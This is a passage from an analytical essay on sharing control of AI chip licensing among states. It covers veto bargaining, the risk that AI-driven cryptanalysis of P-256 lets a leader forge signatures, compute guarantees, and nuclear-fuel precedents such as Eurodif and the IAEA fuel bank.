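The leader has held most of the advantages so far, but a share of the key may be most valuable to lagging states. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving each bloc a veto, either through licences that could disable much of the others' computing or through a narrower power to block training runs that advance the frontier. They don't expect states to use the veto often. It would be meant to let lagging states bargain for a slower pace of development or a share of the technology.

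If rule changes need every state's signature, B's veto could offset some of A's leverage over chip supply. A would need B's signature to train a model larger than the current rules allow, and B could ask for next year's chips in return. B's other assets lose value as it falls behind, for example when an embargo cuts its share of the world's computing from 10% to 1.6% in two years, but its vote still counts the same.

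The state that is behind in AI may also have the more believable threat, because it has fewer chips and so loses less if all chips stop. If the states use a common weekly licence, one state's refusal stops everyone's chips. This would hurt both the United States and China, but the United States has several times as much AI computing and would lose far more of the AI services on which its economy increasingly relies.

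But A can leave, which limits what B can extract. If A puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and its chance of winning at 60%, leaving is worth 0.72 to it, and B could demand concessions worth up to 0.28 before A preferred to leave. If A's chance of winning rises to 80%, leaving is worth 0.96, and B can demand only 0.04. B's veto is therefore strongest when the gap in AI capability is small, and it weakens as B needs it more. A state that is behind should settle the terms for sharing technology when it joins and not count on winning them later.

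### What a lagging state could ask for

Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds of promise that might reassure a state falling behind. A balance-of-power guarantee would keep any one state from getting too far ahead. A sovereignty guarantee would let the leader advance but commit it not to use its lead to threaten other states' security.

States could keep the balance by capping the size of training runs, the total computing in each country's data centres, or what AI models can do. Caps on training runs suit governed chips best, because a chip can help measure how much computing a run has used. But the balance could still shift, since better algorithms get more out of the same computing, and a state with more chips can use them to run AI systems that search for better algorithms. Caps on what models can do would address this more directly, but they would require tests that a developer couldn't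 cheat, and a state with more chips could still run more copies of an equally good model.

Sovereignty guarantees require less of the leader. The leader might promise not to develop technology, such as very advanced missile defence, that would neutralise other states' nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar promise in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against each other's missiles. The United States withdrew in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice. A leader might also promise not to deploy powerful new offensive weapons, and prove that its military AI systems could only be used for defence. Aarne and Petrie rank that among their most speculative ideas.

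Leaders would much prefer to give sovereignty guarantees, but Aarne and Petrie explain why laggards might turn them down. The parties can ban the dangerous technologies they foresee, but AI research may produce others. By the time one appeared, the laggard would be far behind in wealth and technology and in a poor position to demand a new ban. That seems a strong reason for B to insist on keeping some balance of power from the start, even though A will resist this more than it would resist guarantees. A key share suits B's demand fairly well because it can help enforce a cap on training, though it can do little to enforce a promise about missile defence.

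### Vetoes compared with sabotage

Lagging states might be able to restrain a leader without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the major powers already face a kind of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals can sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. Each state knows this and so has a reason not to try. Aarne and Petrie call a mutual veto a less explosive version of the same idea.

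A veto would be much safer to use than sabotage. Everyone would know who had refused to sign and why, the chips would survive, and a new signature could restart them the same day. A state whose data centre burns down may not know who did it, and may retaliate against the wrong country. The treaty could also protect states that cannot sabotage a superpower's data centres by giving them a veto.

Sabotage works on any data centre that a rival can find and reach, whether or not its chips accept a shared key. If A escaped the rules or moved its work to ungoverned chips, B's veto would have no effect, and the threat of sabotage by a stronger state might be the only check left on A. A shared switch among rivals would therefore still depend on something like MAIM to discourage escape. States would have to consider sabotage less often, but they would still need the ability to carry it out.

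### Whether a leader could forge signatures

A state with a large enough lead in AI might not need the other key-holders. If it could work out the private key from the public one stored on every chip, it could sign alone, however many signatures the treaty required. Giving each state a separate key wouldn't prevent this if all the keys used the same kind of signature.

Forged licences would let A run chips but not stop anyone else's, because chips under a licence scheme stop when signatures are missing. The damage would be greater if A could also forge approval for new rules or firmware. A could then send other states' chips an update that their owners would have good reason to believe was genuine.

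AI has recently made this possibility much less remote. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results that one of its models had found about lattices, the regular grids of points on which the main post-quantum standards rely. These standards are meant to withstand quantum computers, which could break most older signatures. One result is a quantum algorithm for problems related to ML-DSA, the standard for post-quantum signatures. Its running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, but far more slowly than cryptographers had expected for the best attack.

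The result doesn't let anyone forge an ML-DSA signature. The speed-up appears only for enormous structures, while the standards use small ones (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers estimated that attacking even the standards' smallest versions would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations. NIST (2026) announced on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) kept its timetable for adopting them (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). But CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, and nobody knows whether it will ever become practical.

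An unpublished discovery is more worrying for a chip-licensing scheme. On 2 December, three American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. They said the findings posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The NSA told operators of classified American systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately (NSA 2026). None of the agencies said which algorithms were affected.

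Cryptographers have tried to infer which algorithms are broken from the NSA's guidance, which tells operators to look for certain older ones. These include elliptic-curve signatures with 256-bit keys, such as the very common P-256. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought, and that ML-DSA is fine. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) reaches a similar view of P-256 but stresses that nobody outside knows how much an attack would cost. *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* (Petersson, 2026) reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken, but learned no details. This is all inference and hearsay, but it consistently suggests that P-256 is weak. That matters for governed chips because the main version of Petrie's off-switch checks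 its licences with elliptic-curve signatures.

### Unequal knowledge of the danger

The way news of AI discoveries in cryptography spread shows what a gap in AI capability could mean for states that share keys. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) cites press reports that attribute the discoveries to OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies. The companies told the US government. Britain, one of its closest allies, learned of the finding through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid but would not name the algorithms. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understands that the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy.

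If the United States, Britain and three other states had been sharing a chip key that week, one of them would have known before the others whether its partners' signatures were safe. Some of the others might still not know. The American agencies' public warning counts in their favour, since a state that meant to forge signatures would hardly have given one, but they could have chosen to say nothing. Whitehouse also predicted that criminals wouldn't be able to exploit the discovery and that it would remain "the domain of national security". That prediction is much less reassuring for a state that shares a key with other states' intelligence services than for someone with a bank account.

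### Replacing signatures that are built into chips

Replacing a weak algorithm is hard even when everyone agrees it has to go. From 15 March 2027, Google plans to have Chrome stop trusting website certificates that depend on P-256 authority keys, which gives the web about 15 weeks to switch. Other systems are slower. *Where else does P-256 live?* (Hurst, 2026) reports that 16 of the 19 top-level keys behind American caller ID use P-256 and don't expire until 2035 or later. IANA had planned to create the domain name system's first P-256 root key on 30 April 2027, about six weeks after Chrome's deadline.

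The problem is worse in hardware. Garrett notes that most security chips in computers more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and one older kind of signature. In Petrie's design, the key-holders couldn't replace the public key or the signature-checking circuit, because both are wired into the chip. If elliptic-curve signatures became forgeable, the key-holders couldn't even retire the affected chips by withholding licences, because forged licences could keep them running. If a quarter of the stock were replaced each year, half of the weak chips would still be in use two years after the factory switched to a better design.

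Putting the signature check in firmware would let the key-holders change the algorithm with an update. But if the chip uses a broken algorithm to check that updates are genuine, an attacker can forge one. The new algorithm therefore has to be installed before the old one is broken, or the chip has to support a second kind of signature from the start. If someone breaks the old algorithm in secret, the key-holders have little chance of replacing it in time.

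Petrie anticipated the problem and suggests protecting some security blocks on a chip with elliptic-curve signatures and others with post-quantum ones. Since a chip needs most of its blocks to work properly, a forger would have to defeat several algorithms. CIRG likewise recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. The main drawback is that each post-quantum block would need more circuitry to process longer signatures. The smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for P-256. The extra circuitry seems acceptable for a chip with 80 billion transistors.

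Petrie would also include blocks that rely on a secret shared with the authoriser instead of public-key signatures. This protects them from the attacks that threaten elliptic curves and lattices. But someone has to put that secret into each chip at the factory, and a manufacturer that kept a copy could produce those blocks' licences alone. The key-holders could accept this if such blocks were a minority on each chip, because the manufacturer could not then run the chip with only its copy. If new attacks left these blocks as the only ones that states could trust, control would return to whoever had programmed them.

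## What would have to be shared besides the keys

A share of the key gives state B a say over licences, but it doesn't give B any chips, factories or AI models. An agreement that also protected B from A's other kinds of power would have to share some of those things. Most of the proposals would require A to give up far more than a key share does. One of the less demanding ones is a promise that B's existing chips can never stop completely.

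### A minimum of computing that nobody can revoke

Aarne and Petrie's baseline ruleset is a "bill of rights" that would let small clusters run any computation. If the key-holders couldn't agree on the next firmware update, chips would fall back to this baseline instead of locking. Aarne and Petrie think a generous baseline could make the rule for extending old updates unnecessary. It might also make majority voting more acceptable, because a state that disliked a new rule could stay on the baseline. But they doubt a major state would tolerate being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

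The value of the guarantee depends on how large a cluster it covers. One possible size is 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would let owners keep up to that many outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to run a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each. If B's 100,000 chips were H100s, B could divide them into 6,250 groups of 16 and keep most of its AI services going whatever the key-holders did. Training a large model would be much harder. At 30% of their theoretical speed, 16 H100s would need more than six years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow for any training run. Matching the computation used to train DeepSeek's R1 model, from January 2025, would take about 26 years.

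A reckless laboratory could also own 6,250 groups, which would reach 10<sup>24</sup> calculations in less than ten hours if they worked together without losing any speed. The baseline therefore has to prevent the groups from training a model jointly, even as developers keep finding ways to train over slower connections. Aarne and Petrie expect that FlexHEG devices could probably detect joint training, but detectors need updates. Deciding whether the key-holders can update the baseline seems harder than the engineering. They could use that power to tighten the baseline until it guaranteed nothing, but without updates a serious loophole would stay open for the life of the chip.

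A would lose the ability to threaten a total shutdown, but that is a small loss if it only wants to stop dangerous training. Washington would probably object more strongly, because a smuggler's customers could also run their chips in groups of 16. The baseline also would not help B once its chips wore out.

### Iran's stake in Eurodif

B could try to secure its future chips by buying part of the factory. Iran tried this with nuclear fuel when it bought a stake in Eurodif, a multinational company founded in 1973 that built a plant in France to enrich uranium for its partners. Most power reactors need enriched uranium, which has a higher proportion of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium, and only a few countries produce it on a large scale.

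In 1974 the shah of Iran lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion for the plant, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*. The loan entitled Iran to buy 10% of the output, and in 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment. Iran also indirectly owned 10% of Eurodif. It held 40% of a French-Iranian company, Sofidif, which held 25% of Eurodif, according to a report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*. Iran also owned 20% of a company that was considering a second plant.

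France's partners in Eurodif put up money and bought uranium, but France ran the plant under French law and kept the technology to itself. This reduced the risk that a partner would use the technology to make bombs. Arms Control Today points out that the arrangement also left the partners poorly informed when Eurodif had to decide on new investments.

Iran was the first to break the arrangement. After the revolution of 1979, the year the plant opened, the new government cancelled the agreement and stopped paying because Ayatollah Khomeini initially had no interest in nuclear power. The resulting lawsuit, published in the law reports as *Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif* (2021), concerned damages and the freezing of France's loan repayments. The two governments later agreed to arbitration, and France repaid $330 million as a first step, according to MEES's *Majlis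 Approves Arbitration for Eurodif Dispute* (1987). They settled at the end of 1991, and Iran received a total of $1.6 billion for the loan and interest. American consumer prices had risen about 2.8-fold since 1974, so Iran recovered only about 60% of the loan's original value.

By then Iran wanted the uranium after all. France replied that the contract had expired in 1990 and refused to deliver. Iran kept its shares, but the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) explained that the 1991 agreements gave Iran no right to take enriched uranium and no access to the technology. In 2007 France blocked Iran's dividends under United Nations sanctions. Eurodif supplied almost 100 reactors around the world but never delivered fuel to Iran.

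Iran gave its version in a letter that appears in the IAEA's *Communication datée du 1er mars 2010 reçue du Représentant permanent* (2010). Its ambassador called it astonishing that a country that owned 10% of Eurodif and had lent $1 billion had received no enrichment services. The letter doesn't mention that Iran had cancelled the agreement. Eurodif is therefore weaker evidence of bad faith by the supplier than Iran suggests, but it should still worry state B. Iran eventually got some money back from its investment, but its shares made no difference when it asked for uranium, which required the French government's permission.

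Another complaint in the letter is closer to the risk B faces. Iran says the French government stopped a company from delivering 50 tonnes of Iranian uranium despite a court ruling in Lausanne. If that is accurate, a buyer can win in court and still not get its goods when the supplier's government blocks the export.

Russia later proposed that Iran stop enriching uranium at home and join a venture in Russia. Iran pointed to Eurodif as a reason to make its own fuel. B could draw the same conclusion from one missed delivery of chips and start building the industry it had given up because of the agreement.

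### Supply contracts that are harder to break

A commercial contract would usually excuse A's chipmaker if A's government banned the export, so the government would have to make the promise itself, in a treaty. B should also avoid paying far in advance, because Iran's loan left France holding both the money and the uranium.

A could instead deposit money in a third country and forfeit it to B if A missed a year's delivery. At the price that Scher and colleagues give for H100s, B's 25,000 replacement chips cost about $780 million a year, so a deposit of twice that would be $1.56 billion. The risk of losing it would discourage A from starting an embargo over a minor quarrel. In a serious one, A might accept the loss, and B would receive the money but still have no chip supplier.

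B could also make its own promises depend on A's deliveries. If B had agreed not to build a chip industry, a missed shipment would release it from that promise. The clause would not burden A as long as A delivered, so B could learn a good deal about A's intentions if A refused it. But a chip factory takes years to build, so B would need to keep some engineers and a small production line for the threat to be believable.

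### The nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, approached the same problem differently, by keeping a reserve of low-enriched uranium (the kind power reactors use) for member states that suddenly lose their supply. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett for the reserve if others gave $100 million. The United States contributed $49 million, the European Union €24.4 million, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates $10 million each, and Norway $5 million, according to Japan's atomic energy agency, JAEA.

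The bank took nine years to set up. The IAEA's board approved it in December 2010, and Kazakhstan agreed in August 2015 to host it for ten years at a rent of one euro a year. The first uranium arrived on 17 October 2019 (Dalton, 2019, *First Delivery Sees $150 Million Kazakhstan Facility Become Operational*). A second delivery that December completed the stock of 90 tonnes, enough to fill one large reactor or refuel it three times, which would keep it running for three or four years.

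Rauf (2015), a former IAEA official, describes how the agency tried to keep suppliers' politics out of the bank. Some supplier states wanted the IAEA to ask their permission before passing their uranium on. The IAEA insisted on buying only uranium that it could release by its own rules. It owns the stock, and staff at the surrounding plant need its permission to enter the store except in an emergency. Because Kazakhstan is landlocked, the IAEA also signed an agreement with Russia's state nuclear company that protects shipments across Russia from interference.

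These terms give the bank much better legal protection than Iran had at Eurodif, and a chip-licensing office could ask for similar ones. But such terms would not protect the office's staff from every kind of pressure. In 2025 the United States sanctioned judges of the International Criminal Court, even though the court has legal immunities in the Netherlands, where it sits.

Under IAEA rules, a state can get the uranium only if it has no other way to get fuel, so a quarrel with one supplier is not enough. It must also accept inspections of all its nuclear material and pay the full cost of restocking. In its latest report, the agency must have found no diversion of the state's nuclear material, and its board must have no open question about the state's compliance. Iran, whose nuclear programme has been before the board for most of the time since 2003, would usually not have qualified.

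Conditions like these make sense for a chip reserve, since nobody wants to resupply a laboratory that has just broken the rules. But if an unresolved accusation were enough to disqualify B, A could cut off B's chips and then block its access to the reserve by accusing it of cheating. The rules should therefore require a finding against B before disqualifying it, and set a deadline for reaching that finding.

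No state had asked for any of the bank's uranium by August 2024, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* (2024). The bank was still operating when IAEA experts reviewed its safety in September 2025 (Ulba Metallurgical Plant's *Mission complete* (2025)). A simpler explanation for the lack of requests than the bank discouraging political embargoes, which it may do, is that a state that lost one supplier could usually find another. Rauf notes that in 2015 the world could enrich more uranium than it needed, and several countries sold it. The bank's stock is enough for three refuellings, less than 1% of the 380 or more that the market provided each year. A buyer of leading AI chips would find it much harder to replace a supplier.

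The bank also requires less in return than many AI proposals, under which B might have to give up its chip industry. Members keep their right to build their own enrichment plants, according to the IAEA.

### Why chips make a poor stockpile

Low-enriched uranium does not deteriorate, so the fuel that reached Kazakhstan in 2019 can still produce as much electricity as it could then. A chip reserve filled at the same time would have contained Nvidia V100s, each about an eighth as fast as the H100, which came out in 2022.

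A chip reserve's share of the world's computing power would shrink as fast as that of a state under embargo. If world computing grew 2.5-fold a year, the reserve would have 1% of its original share left after five years. At 1.5-fold growth, it would have 13%. The fuel bank took nine years from approval to its last delivery, and a chip bank that ordered all its stock at the start of such a period would be too small to be useful by the end.

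This matters less if B only wants to keep its hospitals and tax office running. It could store 50,000 chips, enough to replace two years' worth of worn-out ones, for about $1.6 billion. It could keep the reserve reasonably up to date by using the oldest chips each year and buying new ones to replace them. The $1.6 billion is ten times the fuel bank's budget and would cover only one country, but many governments could afford it.

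A reserve is impractical for a state trying to keep up with its rivals. In the earlier example, the world has 100 units of computing and the state has 10. To keep its 10% share through a two-year embargo, the state would need 62.5 units by the end, so it would have to store 52.5 units now, which is more than half of all the computing in the world.

The alternative is a right to a fixed share of future production, like the one Iran had at Eurodif. B would receive new chips, and more of them as the industry grew. But the right would be worth nothing if A refused to deliver, while chips already in B's warehouse are out of A's reach. B would do best to have both, with enough chips in storage to last until a second supplier could take over.

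A jointly owned chip bank would also need its suppliers' permission to release chips. Nearly all leading chips depend on American technology, so Washington could use its export rules to block a release. To rule this out, Washington would have to waive that right in advance, for buyers it couldn't yet name. If the stored chips were governed, their firmware might also expire in the warehouse, and B would then need the key-holders' help to start them.

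### Dividing the supply chain on purpose

Aarne and Petrie mention in a footnote that states could distribute chip production so that no state or bloc could make chips alone. This would address the problem of unequal exit, because A couldn't leave the agreement and quickly build ungoverned chips.

Done carelessly, it would make embargoes easier. If each of three blocs controlled one essential stage, any of them could stop production for everyone. The better arrangement is to give each stage to two blocs and leave each bloc without one stage:

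- Bloc 1 makes logic dies and memory.
- Bloc 2 makes memory and does the packaging.
- Bloc 3 does the packaging and makes logic dies.

Any two blocs can then make complete chips, but none can do it alone. This gives the same protection as a key that needs two of three signatures, but it relies on factories instead of numbers. The arrangement quickly becomes expensive as more states join. To let any three of five states produce chips while preventing any two from doing so, the states would have to divide production into ten stages and put each stage in three countries, which would take at least 30 factories.

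Factories also differ from signatures because they have limited capacity. Suppose each bloc in the example does half the work at its two stages. If bloc 1 left, the others could make only half as many logic dies and half as much memory, so the world's chip output would fall by half. The remaining blocs could avoid this only by paying for factories that normally stood idle. A departing bloc could also keep making chips for a while from parts it had stored, as Chinese chipmakers did with foreign memory.

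The United States and China would both have to reverse their policies by stopping short of self-sufficiency in chipmaking and letting inspectors confirm that they had. The United States set aside $39 billion for domestic chip manufacturing in 2022, and China has spent years trying to fill the last gaps in its own supply chain. They might agree to stop if they feared a race more than each other, but neither seems likely to go first. Someone would also need to build a second source of EUV lithography machines, which ASML took about two decades to develop.

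### Jointly owned factories

Joint ownership works better when each partner has a plant on its own soil. Urenco, Eurodif's European rival, operates under an agreement between Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, and each of the three has an enrichment plant. A partner that fell out with the others would still have the plant in its own country.

Sharing the technology would also make it easier to steal. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, took Urenco's centrifuge designs to Pakistan for its nuclear weapons programme. Eurodif protected its technology by keeping its partners away from it. A chip-making state would face the same choice, and to share its technology it would have to trust B with manufacturing secrets that its companies had spent billions on.

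The chip industry already has joint factories. TSMC is building one in Dresden in which three European companies each own 10%, the same stake that Iran had in Eurodif. If Taiwan and Germany quarrelled, the building would still be in Germany. But the factory will make older types of chip, and it would need TSMC's engineers as well as parts and chemicals from abroad. A leading-edge factory in B would need the same kinds of outside help. Still, B could keep making chips for some time after A stopped cooperating, so it would have longer to find that help than if it only had a warehouse.

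### Shared models and joint projects

Factories would take years to narrow a gap in AI capability, but A could narrow it much sooner by sharing its best models. An online subscription wouldn't help much, because A could cancel it in a day. Aarne and Petrie describe a stronger version, in which A would send the model itself to run on B's FlexHEG chips. The chips would stop B from copying the model or removing its safeguards, but B could use it in private and A couldn't take it back.

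They also consider having the chips refuse to run a new model until its developer had shared it with the other states. This is difficult without a trusted third party to hold a copy and release it. They think states would more likely expect one another to share, perhaps at a market price, and punish a refusal by other means.

A copy of the model that A can't take back gives B a much better guarantee than a subscription, but B would have to inspect the model as well as the chip. A could train the model to give poor advice on certain subjects, and nobody has a reliable way to rule that out. The model would also become outdated, so B would still depend on A for the next one. A would run a greater risk of theft, since someone could steal the model by defeating just one governed chip, and such chips would now be in several countries.

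A joint international project would go further by putting all frontier development in one place. Every member would have a claim to the results, and the chips would help show that nobody was running a rival project. Aarne and Petrie call this a significant political demand, though they think such a project might grow out of sharing or vetoes. Scher and colleagues object that a joint project would still try to build superintelligence before anyone knew how to control it. The treaty they propose would halt that work and offer other countries access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. They admit this would mean giving up the American lead.

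Rivals can sometimes keep a joint project going. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, has seven members, including the United States, China and Russia, and it kept receiving Russian parts after the invasion of Ukraine. It is also many years late, partly because the members insisted on dividing the manufacturing among themselves. Others would overtake an AI project that slow unless its members could stop them. Fusion also has no military value yet, so members don't give up much by staying in.

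The leading state has the least reason to agree. In Aarne and Petrie's two-bloc model, a state with an 80% chance of winning the race slightly prefers to stay out of even an equal agreement. Having to hand over its models as well would make joining less attractive, unless the others paid for them or convinced it that the race was more dangerous than it had thought. B would also want to know where the project's data centres were and whose law applied there, since Iran's partnership in Eurodif failed over those issues.

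### What each measure can reach

In this table, "joint custody" means that several states guard the signing keys and inspect production together. "Shared supply" covers contracts, reserves, divided production and joint factories.

| Source of power | Split key | Open firmware | Joint custody | Shared supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Yes, if no state can run or stop chips alone | Shows how the chip checks licences | Protects the key shares | No, if the new chips need the same licences |
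| Hidden switch | No | Finds one in the code, but not in the circuits | Makes one harder to install | A second maker limits how many chips one switch can stop |
| Legal pressure on holders | Partly, because A has to pressure more of them | No | Partly, if the shares are in different countries | Partly, because holders have less to fear from an embargo |
| Fabrication | No | No | Inspectors can look for secret production | Yes, if any one bloc can drop out and none can produce alone |
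| Future supply | No | Helps others write updates | No | Partly, while reserves last or A keeps its promises |
| Capability gap | A veto can slow the leader | No | Can help to detect cheating | Slowly, by giving others more chips |

Shared supply would also make the split key safer, because key-holders with two years of chips in reserve could more easily refuse to help A stop B's chips. B therefore has a good reason to help pay for the other key-holders' reserves as well as its own.
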